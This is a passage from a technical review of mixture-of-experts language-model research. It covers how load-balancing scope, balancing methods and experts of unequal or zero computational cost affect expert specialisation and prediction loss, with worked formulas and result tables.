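The version with shared inputs is closer to an MoE layer, where the router could send any token to any expert. If the result carries over, specialisation depends on the size of an expert relative to its task. Making the experts larger without changing the task should weaken specialisation, but making the task harder as well might preserve it. Béna and Goodman did not test this, and their network has no router to keep a module from processing an input.

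Modules specialised more when they shared an output than when each had its own and the network used the more confident one. With separate outputs, a single module often determined most of the answers. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised, although determining the answer and supplying information are arguably different jobs.

Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input. With many links between the modules, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules initially represented the visible digit. A single score per module hides these changes, which could matter for any network that processes a sequence.

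Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) later tested a related question on a harder task in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. They measured specialisation by mutual information, which is how much knowing the most active module reveals about the image's class. The maximum with four modules is 1.39. An ordinary network scored 0.036, and one with a penalty that concentrates its weights within the modules scored only 0.049.

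A different training rule raised the score to 0.649. It kept only the module with the strongest response active for each image, and added a loss that rewarded a clear choice of module for each image and even use of the modules overall. Accuracy was within about one percentage point of the ordinary network's. Béna and Goodman's negative result therefore also held in a larger network with real photographs. Competition for inputs made the modules specialise, which modular weights had not done.

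### From 2 rules to 32

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, asked whether networks find the ideal division of labour as the number of jobs increases. In their simplest task, the network receives two numbers and a label for a rule, and each rule is a different weighted sum:

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

If rule 1 has weights 2 and 1 and rule 2 has weights −1 and 3, the inputs 4 and 5 should give 13 under rule 1 and 11 under rule 2. Other versions of the task suit recurrent networks and attention. The researchers trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules, always with as many modules as rules, and compared four designs:

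- The monolithic network has no modules.
- The modular network learns its gate weights from the numbers and the rule label.
- A third design, "Modular-op", learns them from the rule label alone.
- The ideal network, "GT-Modular", has no routing to learn because the label directly selects one module per rule.

To see why they needed several measures, take a network with four equally common rules and four modules. One of their measures of collapse looks only at the least used module:

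$$C_{\text{worst}} = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

Here $R$ is the number of rules and $p(m)$ is the average gate weight of module $m$. One of their measures of specialisation is based on the mutual information $I$ between modules and rules:

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R}$$

Both run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). They give quite different verdicts on the same network:

| Routing pattern | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
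|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| Two modules take one rule each, one takes two rules, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module has equal weight on every rule | 0 | 1 |

The last row has perfectly even loads and no specialisation. Another measure, alignment, compares the gate weights with the closest one-to-one matching of modules and rules. It has to consider every possible matching because the modules are numbered arbitrarily. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) also allows for arbitrary numbering in its definition of specialisation, and shows that data without task labels cannot determine which expert belongs to which task.

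The ideal network performed best in most comparisons. The learned modular network beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, the monolithic network was about as good and sometimes better. With many rules, ideal routing had a large advantage, but the learned networks also collapsed the most and specialised the least.

The learned networks had the capacity for better routing, but training did not find that routing. Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough neurons, the modular network can represent everything the ideal network can. Showing the router only the rule label, which is all it needs, reduced both problems slightly.

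This is the closest any of the small-scale studies comes to testing a more complex task, and the result is discouraging for pathways. But the added complexity consists only of more rules, each as easy as before. The number of modules grew along with the number of rules, so either could have caused the decline. $C_{\text{worst}}$ also becomes stricter as modules are added, since one idle module gives a score of 1 whether there are two modules or 32. This stricter measure cannot fully explain the decline, because the average collapse and the mutual information, which Mittal and colleagues normalise for the number of modules, got worse as well.

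A bigger limitation is that they used no load balancing, ran every module on every input and did not tune the training settings. Balancing would probably bring the idle modules into use, but as the table shows, a network can have even loads without any specialisation. Rossigneux and Haroun's image classifiers give some idea of the effect of balancing. With a learned top-1 router and standard balancing losses, going from 4 modules to 16 lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 51.0%, although the network still used its modules fairly evenly. The mutual information, as a share of its maximum, fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. Their competition method lost only about one point of accuracy over the same range, so adding modules does not inevitably reduce accuracy that much.

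### Routing by task in a small transformer

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* also shows a gap between what a network can represent and what it learns. The paper represents knowledge as sentence templates and tables of facts. Combining the template "___ is in ___" with the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain produces two sentences, which together form one task. Another task might cover languages and the countries where people speak them.

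Its main theorem is that a transformer with one MoE layer can store any finite set of such tasks with one expert per task. The proof constructs the network by hand, with one attention head to encode the words of the template and another to encode the subject, such as Paris. The router uses only the template, so it sends "Paris is in" and "Madrid is in" to the same expert, which looks up the country. If a task has $T$ templates of at most $L$ words each and fewer than $N$ facts, its expert needs at most $LT + N$ neurons. With five templates of up to ten words and 200 facts, that is around 250 neurons, however many other tasks the network stores.

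The construction appears to work only if the first words of each template identify the task. If sentences from two tasks began the same way, the router would get the same vector for both and could not send them to different experts. More importantly, the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient training can find a division of labour, but their proof relies on a carefully staged procedure. The data come from several clusters, each with its own function to learn. They first train the experts while the router stays fixed. Small random differences make some experts slightly better on one cluster than on another, which gives the router a gradient that points it to the right clusters. They then restart the experts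 and train them under the new routing. They also prove that an ordinary network without experts fails to detect the clusters. Language models' routers and experts are normally trained together on much messier data, so the result does not show that gradient training usually produces specialisation.

The experiment in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* uses facts from Wikidata, with five templates and 200 pairs of entities per task. The transformer has a single layer, vectors of only 30 numbers and top-1 routing. With 20 tasks and seven experts, tasks matched up with experts only when the training loss rewarded routing by task, as Case 1 described. For this loss, the researchers assigned an expert to each task and penalised each token by the negative logarithm of the router's probability for that expert, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about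 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The match is expected because the loss specifies each task's expert, but it shows that the router was not too simple to tell the tasks apart.

These are the accuracies for 20 tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Experts | Prediction loss only | With load balancing | With task-routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
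| 5 | 88.7% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| 7 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| 9 | 86.9% | 87.5% | 90.7% |

The task-routing loss beat the plain prediction loss in 14 of the 16 combinations of 10 to 40 tasks with three to nine experts, by an average of about one percentage point. The advantage was largest with nine experts. But even a single expert came within a few points of the best result, so separating the tasks could improve results only slightly.

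### When specialisation pays

Mittal and colleagues found large benefits from ideal routing when there were many rules, while aligned routing barely helped the small transformer. This is probably because the tasks interfere to different degrees. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, the same two numbers require different answers under different rules, so a module that serves several rules has to keep those rules separate. The facts that Paris is in France and that people speak Hindi in India do not conflict, so one expert can store both. Kawata and colleagues' proof fits this explanation, since they deliberately chose tasks whose gradients conflict across clusters.

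*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also describes a network that gained little from using more of its experts. Repairing the collapse made the routing more diverse, but average accuracy went from 66.5% to 67.8%, a difference well within the noise. With six runs, the experiment could not rule out a gain of a few points. Still, it suggests that the experts had not learned complementary functions, even though the router treated different inputs differently.

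Such small benefits may be why ordinary training often leaves tasks unseparated, as in Cook and colleagues' baseline. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues make the general point that an architecture can guarantee that a network combines modules, but not that the modules specialise.

### Three studies, three kinds of score

The three studies agree that separate modules do not guarantee separate functions, but they measure function differently. Béna and Goodman measure which digit can be read from a module's activity. Mittal and colleagues measure which module gets the gate weight for a rule. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* shows the share of each task's tokens that goes to each expert, without reducing it to a score. A module could look specialised by one measure but not by another, for instance if it contains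 information about both digits but uses only one.

None of these measures shows how removing a module affects performance on the original task. Even Béna and Goodman's ablation tests a classifier they trained afterwards, rather than the network's own answers. Rossigneux and Haroun did disable modules in their image classifiers, with mixed results. In the layer where competition had raised mutual information eighteenfold, disabling a module lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the others. That gap of 11.0 points was hardly larger than the 10.6 points in the ordinary network. In the next layer, the gap was clearly larger with competition, at 18.2 points against 6.8. So a router can sort inputs by class much more sharply without accuracy on particular classes depending much more on particular modules.

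The choice of measure can also make a network look less modular than it is. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that researchers often look for separate sets of neurons for separate tasks. Many networks fail this test because single neurons respond to mixtures of features. The paper looks for other ways to decompose the network and uses ablation to check whether the resulting parts have separate functions.

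### Specialisation without built-in modules

Specialisation may not require modular wiring. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained an ordinary network with three layers of 300 neurons on five known rules, such as adding or multiplying two binary numbers. They added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes the network to use fewer connections. They measured how much each weight affected each rule, and kept only the weights most important to one rule at a time. These small subnetworks largely kept their performance on their own rule and did worse on the others, but they kept less of that performance when the network was trained without the penalty.

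This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that scarce resources encourage specialisation, even though this network had no predefined modules. A penalty for using connections may therefore encourage specialisation more than the wiring itself does. Cook and colleagues' routing penalty, which discourages the use of large experts, could work for a similar reason.

Shi and colleagues found specialisation mostly in the later layers. The deepest set of hidden weights scored 0.88 on their measure of how strongly weights serve a single rule when the penalty was strong, compared with 0.28 without a penalty, while the first layer remained largely shared. The physics model in Case 1 had the opposite pattern, with separate routes in the first layer and mostly shared ones later. A plausible explanation is that the two networks have to distinguish their tasks at different points. The physics model received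 a task label with its input, whereas Shi and colleagues' network received the same input for all five rules and had to produce a separate output for each. A language model usually has no such label, so its early layers may have too little information to choose a route by task.

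## Case 3: load-balancing results tested in a model 35 times larger

Researchers designed the tasks in Case 2 to have a known ideal division of work, but ordinary text has none, since nobody knows which expert should process a given word. Falke and colleagues trained small MoE language models on real text in eight languages, where the natural ideal is to give each language its own experts. How far the experts specialised depended mainly on the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which their loads had to be even. In a model with 35 times as many parameters, a wider scope lowered prediction error too. But the researchers did not measure specialisation in that model, so they confirmed the effect on prediction error but not their explanation for it.

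### Eight languages and a reference router

The training text is Wikipedia in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, in equal amounts. Because a router assigns experts to each token separately, Falke and colleagues chose languages with different scripts, so that a single token would often be enough to identify its language. Synthetic data would have been easier to separate, but they wanted to stay close to ordinary language modelling.

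The standard model has one layer with 32 experts and top-4 routing, which leaves exactly four experts for each language. It has 270 million total parameters.

Some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, appear in all eight languages. To identify them, the researchers trained a classifier to guess each token's language without seeing the surrounding text. It was right 79% of the time. They counted a token as language-specific if the classifier was correct and confident, and as generic otherwise.

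They then built a reference router that sends every language-specific token to its language's four experts. It learns where to send generic tokens, which can go to any expert. The loss was lowest when about half of all tokens counted as language-specific, and this version beat every learned router in the study. When every token had to go to its language's experts, the loss was higher than with ordinary learned routing.

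### Routing purity and expert utilisation

Routing purity is Falke and colleagues' measure of specialisation:

$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of routing assignments that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ is the share that go to expert $i$ and come from language $d$. If an expert's tokens are 70% Thai, 20% Hindi and 10% German, it contributes 0.7 to the average. An expert that receives equal shares of all eight languages contributes 0.125. The calculation leaves out generic tokens.

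Expert utilisation measures how evenly the model uses its experts:

$$\text{Utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\left(f_i, \frac{1}{E}\right)$$

Suppose four experts have loads of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each load is capped at an even share, 0.25, so utilisation is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the total amount by which the two least busy experts fall short of an even share.

Neither purity nor utilisation is enough on its own. Purity gives every expert the same weight, so an expert that receives only a hundred tokens, all of them Thai, counts as a perfect specialist. Utilisation can be perfect even when every expert receives every language. High purity and high utilisation are compatible here because the languages are equally large and each can have its own four experts. But purity doesn't measure whether the model needs an expert for the tokens it receives.

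### Why balancing within one sequence keeps related tokens apart

Large models train on many chips at once. Each chip processes a small part of the batch, sometimes only one sequence (a fixed-length stretch of text, often from a single source). *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that most open-source training frameworks calculate the balancing loss separately on each chip, so each calculation covers only a few sequences.

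The earlier example, in which German tokens go to experts 1 and 2 and Korean tokens to experts 3 and 4, shows why this discourages specialisation. Suppose there are two equally long sequences, one in each language, and the router gives each selected expert a probability of 0.5.

1. Over the German sequence alone, the loads and average probabilities are both (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The balancing loss is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, twice its value under even routing.
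2. The Korean sequence also gives a loss of 2, so the average over the two sequences is 2.
3. Training reduces this loss by moving some German tokens to experts 3 and 4 and some Korean tokens to experts 1 and 2. If the balancing loss is strong enough, every expert ends up with both languages.
4. Over both sequences together, every load and every average probability is 0.25, so the loss is already 1. All four experts get the same downward push, which has no effect because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

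A wider scope therefore stops penalising specialisation, but the experts will still specialise only if that helps the model predict the next token.

Putting several sources into one sequence would help a little. Falke and colleagues used 8,192-token sequences, each from one language. Documents in Dolma3, the general training mix for their larger model, average about 1,650 tokens, so a sequence could hold around five. A batch can be far more varied than a single sequence because it contains dozens or thousands of them.

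Widening the scope takes little communication, since the chips only need to share one load per expert. If the chips cannot process the whole batch at once, they can add up the loads over successive parts of it. Qiu and colleagues found that this works almost as well.

### Results from 98 small models

Falke and colleagues trained the small model in 98 configurations. They varied the scope from one sequence to all 64 in the batch, and the weight of the balancing loss from 1 to about 0.00003. They also tried expert biases and two algorithms that assign tokens so that the loads are exactly or nearly even.

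With a scope of one sequence, weakening the balancing loss raised purity and lowered utilisation along a nearly straight line. Wider scopes allowed higher purity and higher utilisation together. Models with a better combination of the two tended to have lower validation loss (rank correlation −0.80). The same patterns appeared when the researchers used seven languages instead of eight, or 40 experts instead of 32. When they split the experts into smaller ones, the best models had somewhat less even loads.

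The four balancing methods performed about equally well at a wide scope. Falke and colleagues call the choice of method a minor factor, but they tested expert biases only at the widest scope. Qiu and colleagues tested them at both narrow and wide scopes in a 3.4-billion-parameter model. With a scope of four sequences, the biases gave a perplexity of 8.521, compared with 8.167 for the balancing loss. With 512 sequences, the perplexities were 8.080 and 8.038. So the method seems to matter much more when the scope is narrow, although the two versions also computed their gate weights differently.

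Token dropping cancelled the benefit of balancing over a wide scope. Many MoE models limit how many tokens an expert may process at once and skip the excess. Suppose a chip holds one German sequence of 8,192 tokens. With top-4 routing over 32 experts, an even share is 1,024 tokens per expert, and a typical rule might allow twice that, or 2,048. If the router sent every token to the same four experts specialised in German, each would receive 8,192 tokens and skip three quarters. Under strict limits of this kind, the lowest loss came from strong balancing over a small scope, which avoids dropping tokens but prevents specialisation.

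Falke and colleagues also trained all 98 configurations on Dolma3. The combined score for purity and utilisation, still measured on the eight-language models, barely predicted which configurations had a low loss on Dolma3 (rank correlation −0.28). Someone who compared routing methods in small models by their ordinary validation loss would therefore have missed most of the differences seen in the eight-language test.

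They blame noise and the natural imbalance of a general training mix. The best routing may also differ between eight equally common languages and Dolma3, where topics overlap and differ in size. The larger model helps distinguish these explanations because the researchers trained it on Dolma3 too.

### What carried over to 9.6 billion parameters

Falke and colleagues trained the larger model on two trillion tokens with scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. All versions gave the balancing loss the same weight and reached a utilisation of about 0.96. Validation loss fell clearly as the scope widened. The improvement was largest on specialised text, such as scientific papers and mathematics, and smaller on general web pages.

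This is good evidence that the effect of scope on loss carries over. It also suggests that the small models trained on Dolma3 were too noisy a test, at least for the question of scope. But Falke and colleagues tested only part of what they had found in the small models:

| Finding | 270 million parameters | 9.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A wider scope lowers the loss | Yes, on eight languages | Yes, on Dolma3 |
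| A wider scope allows higher purity at the same utilisation | Yes | Purity not measured |
| Balancing methods perform alike at a wide scope | Yes | Only the balancing loss tested |
| Dropping tokens cancels the benefit | Yes | Not reported |

They infer that the larger model's experts specialised more, because its loss fell while its utilisation stayed the same. This is plausible and fits the larger gains on specialised text. But they could not have calculated purity the same way, because Dolma3 has no clearly defined domains to compare the routing with. A wider scope might have helped further, since even the widest they tried covered less than 3% of the batch of 2,240 sequences.

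The largest model in which they did measure purity has eight layers and 1.27 billion parameters, about five times as many as the standard small model. Its first MoE layer specialised only weakly in every configuration, while its last had a higher purity than any of the one-layer models. Shi and colleagues' network in Case 2 also specialised mainly in its later layers. One possible reason there was that early layers lack the information to choose a route. That can hardly be the whole explanation here, because a token's script usually shows its language from the start.

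Purity describes each layer separately, so even a high value in every layer would not show whether the experts form pathways across layers.

### Evidence from larger models

The effect of scope was already known from larger models when Falke and colleagues built their test. Qiu and colleagues had trained models of up to 43 billion parameters with narrow and wide scopes:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Narrow scope | Perplexity | Wide scope | Perplexity |
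|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 sequences | 8.167 | 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 sequences | 7.347 | 512 sequences | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 sequences | 5.778 | 512 sequences | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 sequences | 5.862 | 128 sequences | 5.779 |

Perplexity fell by 1.4% to 3% in each case. The reduction showed no clear trend with model size, but the scopes and amounts of training also differ, so the table cannot show whether the benefit grows or shrinks in larger models.

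Qiu and colleagues also ran a control to test why a wider scope helps. A wider scope includes more tokens, which makes the estimate of the loads more accurate, and that alone might have explained the benefit. So they calculated the loads from a random sample of the entire batch, with only as many tokens as the narrow scope. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full wide scope. The variety of the tokens therefore mattered much more than their number, as one would expect if narrow balancing keeps related tokens apart. Weakening the narrow balancing loss barely helped, and the best perplexity it achieved was 8.154.

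The scope of balancing matters most early in training. When the researchers switched from 2 sequences to 512 after a tenth of the training steps, they gained only about half the benefit of using 512 throughout. This suggests the routes settle early, so a developer who wants experts to specialise probably can't wait until later to widen the scope.

Qiu and colleagues also looked at specialisation by counting how often each expert processed text from different domains. With narrow balancing, the frequencies were similar across domains and never exceeded 0.15. With wide balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Chinese legal and literary texts shared many of their most-used experts, and few of these were also used often for code. They acknowledge that they relied mainly on selection frequencies and did not validate the specialisation more rigorously. The counts cannot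 show that the model would lose its ability in mathematics without the experts it uses most for that domain.

Expert biases also owe at least part of their reputation to scope. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, adjusts its biases according to the loads over the whole batch. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares this method with balancing losses in smaller models. In those tests, the biases had no advantage over a balancing loss that also covered the whole batch. At one billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with a balancing loss over each sequence and 2.253 with either expert biases or a balancing loss over the batch. At three billion, it was 2.085 with the sequence loss and 2.080 with either of the other two methods.

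DeepSeek's researchers also compared two 16-billion-parameter models and found that experts preferred particular domains more strongly when load was balanced with expert biases than with a balancing loss. In their largest comparison, at about 229 billion parameters, the model with biases also did better on most benchmarks. But they did not test a balancing loss over the whole batch at that size, so the improvement could come from using biases or from balancing load over a larger set of tokens.

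Other researchers have found the same link between scope and specialisation with different routing rules. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) includes models in which experts choose tokens instead of the reverse. The experts' preferences for code or mathematics became sharper as the set of tokens to choose from grew from about 2,000 to 512,000. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) reports sharper domain preferences and slightly uneven loads when balancing applies to the training data as a whole instead of each small batch.

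These studies make it likely that a wide scope encourages specialisation in large models too, but the best evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues and DeepSeek, whose results came first. Falke and colleagues have shown that a test that needs little compute can reproduce a result already known from large models. This is useful, but easier than predicting a new result. Repeating their token-dropping experiment at large scale would better show whether such tests can predict new results.

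### The cost of a wide scope

Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* that "global balance does not imply local balance". If German and Korean tokens use different experts, for example, the loads can be even over the batch but very uneven on a chip that is processing only German, so some chips wait for others.

In Qiu and colleagues' 43-billion-parameter model, widening the scope increased the time per training step from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds. Adding a very weak balancing loss over a narrow scope cut the time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795. DeepSeek-V3 also combines its biases with a very weak balancing loss over each sequence, and it dropped no tokens in training.

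Wide balancing is now common in large models. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Qwen3 as using a balancing loss over the whole batch, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL as using expert biases. Wide balancing may be necessary for models that choose experts by document. In *EMO* (2026), training such a model was unstable with narrow balancing, which works against keeping a document's tokens together.

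### Differences between methods that loss can hide

Two balancing methods can give the same loss and still produce different routers. Ahrac and colleagues found that router vectors were much more alike with a balancing loss than with expert biases. The greater similarity may be partly a useful adjustment, since *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) proves for a simplified case that the balancing loss makes routers ignore directions shared by all tokens' vectors. Ahrac and colleagues' comparison also does not isolate the effect of balancing, because the model with the balancing loss also had a penalty on its router scores. Still, it suggests that Falke and colleagues' phrase "minor factor" applies to loss, purity and utilisation but may not apply to what the router learns.

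The choice of method also matters when the training data change. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained models with 16 to 64 experts per layer and switched the training text to computer code halfway through. A balancing loss responds only to the current imbalance, so some imbalance remains if the prediction loss keeps pushing towards uneven loads. A bias accumulates corrections until the imbalance disappears, but the standard bias changes by the same step however large the imbalance is. Hou and Yurtsever made the step proportional to the imbalance, which restored even loads better than either existing method, with about the same perplexity.

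The balancing loss can also be a misleading measure of balance. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes "Token Gerrymandering", in which the loss improves while the loads become less even. This can happen because the loss multiplies each expert's load by its average probability, and the two can move in opposite directions.

For example, a model with four experts and top-1 routing might send 40% of tokens to expert 1 by a narrow margin, with a probability of 0.28 against 0.24 for each of the others. The remaining tokens are split evenly among experts 2 to 4, and their probability for expert 1 is only 0.01. Expert 1 then has twice the load of any other expert, but its average probability is only about 0.12. The balancing loss is about 0.89, which is lower than the value of 1 for even routing. Utilisation avoids this problem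 because it uses only the loads.

### Why lower loss is only indirect evidence

The temptation to infer specialisation from loss is even greater when adding experts improves a model. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived a worst-case limit on prediction error that includes a cost for the number of possible routes. With $k$ active experts out of $M$, this cost grows with

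$$k \log\left(\frac{eM}{k}\right)$$

For $k = 4$, the expression is about 9.5 with 16 experts and 15.1 with 64, so the theory allows a higher error with more experts. In the experiments, loss rose with this expression when there were at most eight experts for every active one. Above that ratio, the trend reversed. Going from 16 to 64 experts at $k = 4$ reduced the validation loss from 2.73 to 2.37, or perplexity from about 15.3 to 10.7.

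Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the improvement to specialisation but did not measure which tokens the experts received or how the model performed with experts removed. A simpler explanation is that 64 experts hold four times as many weights as 16 experts of the same size. Those extra weights could let the model store more word patterns and facts, even if the division of tokens among experts has little to do with subject or task. The configurations listed in the paper have only 3 to 25 million active parameters, so the point at which more experts start to help could be quite different in a large language model.

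Falke and colleagues' larger model is better evidence because changing the scope did not change the number of weights, so extra capacity cannot explain its lower loss. Its experts might still have specialised in grammar or word type, for example, rather than subject matter, and researchers cannot tell which from the loss alone. They could check by recording which experts process text from labelled sources at each scope, then disabling those experts and measuring the loss on each source.

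## Case 4: experts of unequal cost in language models

In Case 3, all the experts in a model were the same size, and every token used the same number of them. Cook and colleagues' small network had small and large experts, a skip connection with no penalty, and a penalty for using the larger experts. Several language models now have some of these features, including one with 560 billion parameters. They predict about as well as ordinary MoEs, or slightly better, with the same or less computation, and they use more computation on some tokens than on others. It is much less clear whether those tokens are harder, and none of the studies tested whether the models have pathways.

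### Experts of different sizes

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *HMoE*, trained language models with 0.4 and 3 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, whose sizes were in the ratio 9:11:13:15:17:19:21:23. Their first version had no balancing and did no better than an MoE with equal experts. The router preferred the large experts and rarely used the small ones. An ordinary balancing loss did not cure this preference, so they multiplied each expert's load by its size:

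$$L_{\text{penalty}} = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i \, h_i \, P_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the size of expert $i$, and $f_i$ and $P_i$ are its load and average probability, as in the ordinary balancing loss. On its own, this penalty stops moving tokens between experts once $f_i h_i$ is the same for all of them, which means each expert does the same total amount of computation. The smallest expert would then process 23/9, or about 2.6, times as many tokens as the largest. The prediction loss counters this by moving tokens towards the large experts.

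Unlike Cook and colleagues' routing cost, this penalty also balances the load, but it doesn't rise as the model gets better at a task.

Wang and colleagues gave the models in each comparison the same total training computation and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. They used two routing rules, top-k with $k = 2$ and top-p. Top-p routing adds experts from most to least probable until their probabilities sum to at least 0.6, so the number of experts varies from token to token.

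| Model and routing | Equal experts: score | Active parameters | Unequal experts: score | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion, top-k | 43.45 | 163 million | 43.68 | 153 million |
| 0.4 billion, top-p | 42.66 | 173 million | 44.51 | 173 million |
| 3 billion, top-k | 45.64 | 0.77 billion | 45.94 | 0.70 billion |
| 3 billion, top-p | 45.62 | 1.23 billion | 46.53 | 0.68 billion |

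The top-k gains are small enough to be noise, especially since all the experiments used only one random seed. The top-p gains are more convincing, but the models are weak. On one of the six benchmarks, which offers three possible answers, every model scored about 33%, the score expected from guessing.

The experts' sizes should not differ too much. The model did worst when each expert was twice as large as the last, from 1 to 128, apparently because the smallest experts could do very little. Sizes of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4 did better than the evenly spaced sizes in the table.

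Wang and colleagues report that complex tokens go to the larger experts more often, while the small experts process tokens of all kinds. They call this pattern universal, but they show only a few examples and don't define complexity.

Experts of different sizes are also awkward to run, because the usual way of computing many experts at once requires matrices of the same shape. Li describes a later design, MoHGE, in which the router first chooses a group of experts and then experts of different sizes within it. MoHGE has the same drawback and also makes it harder to plan each expert's capacity.

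### Experts that compute nothing

A simpler way to make experts differ in computation is to keep the ordinary experts the same size and add others that need little or no computation. *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced three kinds of these zero-computation experts. A zero expert returns zeros, a copy expert returns its input, and a constant expert returns a mixture of its input and a learned vector. With $k = 2$, the router might send one token to two ordinary experts and another to an ordinary expert and a zero expert. The second token then needs half as much expert computation in that layer. Because the zero-computation experts have almost no weights, every chip can hold a copy of all of them, so no token has to move to another chip to reach one.

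In their balancing loss, Jin and colleagues multiplied the terms for the free experts by a constant $\tau$. If $\tau$ is below 1, overusing a free expert costs less than overusing an ordinary one. With $N$ ordinary and $Z$ free experts, the share of selections that go to ordinary experts should be

$$\frac{\tau N}{\tau N + Z}$$

The largest *MoE++* model has 16 ordinary experts, four free ones and $\tau = 0.75$. The share of selections that go to ordinary experts should therefore be 12/16, which means an average of 1.5 ordinary experts per token. *MoE++*, in the version published at ICLR 2025, reports measured averages of about 1.50 to 1.59 across benchmarks in the model's twelfth layer. So the developers largely set the model's total computation, and the router distributes it among tokens.

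They compared MoE++ with ordinary MoEs at four sizes, training each model on 100 billion tokens:

| Total parameters | Ordinary + free experts | Ordinary MoE: average score | MoE++: average score | Increase in expert speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 + 4 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 25% |
| 1 billion | 16 + 4 | 45.3 | 46.1 | 22% |
| 2 billion | 32 + 8 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 22% |
| 7 billion | 16 + 4 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 28% |

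The gains in speed are solid, but much of the gain in score comes from BoolQ, one of the nine benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and its scores vary between 41% and 61% with little relation to scores on the other benchmarks. Without BoolQ, the improvements shrink to about 1.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 points, still positive at every size but with no clear trend.

Copy experts are the closest match to Cook and colleagues' skip connection. Adding only these to the one-billion-parameter model raised its average on seven benchmarks from 46.6 to 47.2, but nearly all of that gain also came from BoolQ. Including an option that needs no computation seems to reduce the model's total computation without hurting its performance, but it is doubtful that this also improves performance at this size.

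### A free option at 560 billion parameters

The Chinese company Meituan used the idea in a much larger model, LongCat-Flash, which has 560 billion parameters in total (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025, *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*). Its free experts return their input unchanged. The router selects 12 experts for each token, and on average eight of these are ordinary experts. A token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, with an average of 27 billion. The lower limit fits a token that uses no ordinary experts, and the upper limit fits one that uses 12 in every layer.

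The model underuses the experts that require no computation unless training penalizes computation. Wang and colleagues' router similarly favored large experts. The likely reason in both cases is that more computation helps prediction, and without a penalty, nothing in training discourages it.

The LongCat team keeps the average at eight by adjusting the biases of the ordinary experts:

$$\Delta b_i = \mu \left( \frac{8}{12} \cdot \frac{1}{N} - s_i \right)$$

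Here $s_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all selections in the batch, and $\mu$ sets the size of the adjustment. With 100 ordinary experts, each would have a target share of 0.67%, and the bias of an expert with a 1% share would fall in proportion to the excess. Hou and Yurtsever's method in Case 3 also makes proportional adjustments. The biases of the free experts never change, because these experts get the selections left over by the ordinary ones. Selections within a single sequence could still be very uneven, so the team added a balancing loss over groups of experts, with all the free experts in one group.

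After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average number of ordinary experts used per token stayed within 1% of eight in every layer. The standard deviation grew to about three, so one token would often use five ordinary experts and another eleven.

This shows that experts that do no computation can work in a very large model, and that the model will use them selectively. The evidence that they improve prediction comes from a smaller test. It compared a model that used 6 billion active parameters for every token with one that used 4.2 to 7.0 billion, depending on the token, and the same number of ordinary experts on average. The second model had a consistently lower validation loss. The full LongCat-Flash scored about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, but those models differ from it in many other ways.

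### A variable number of experts

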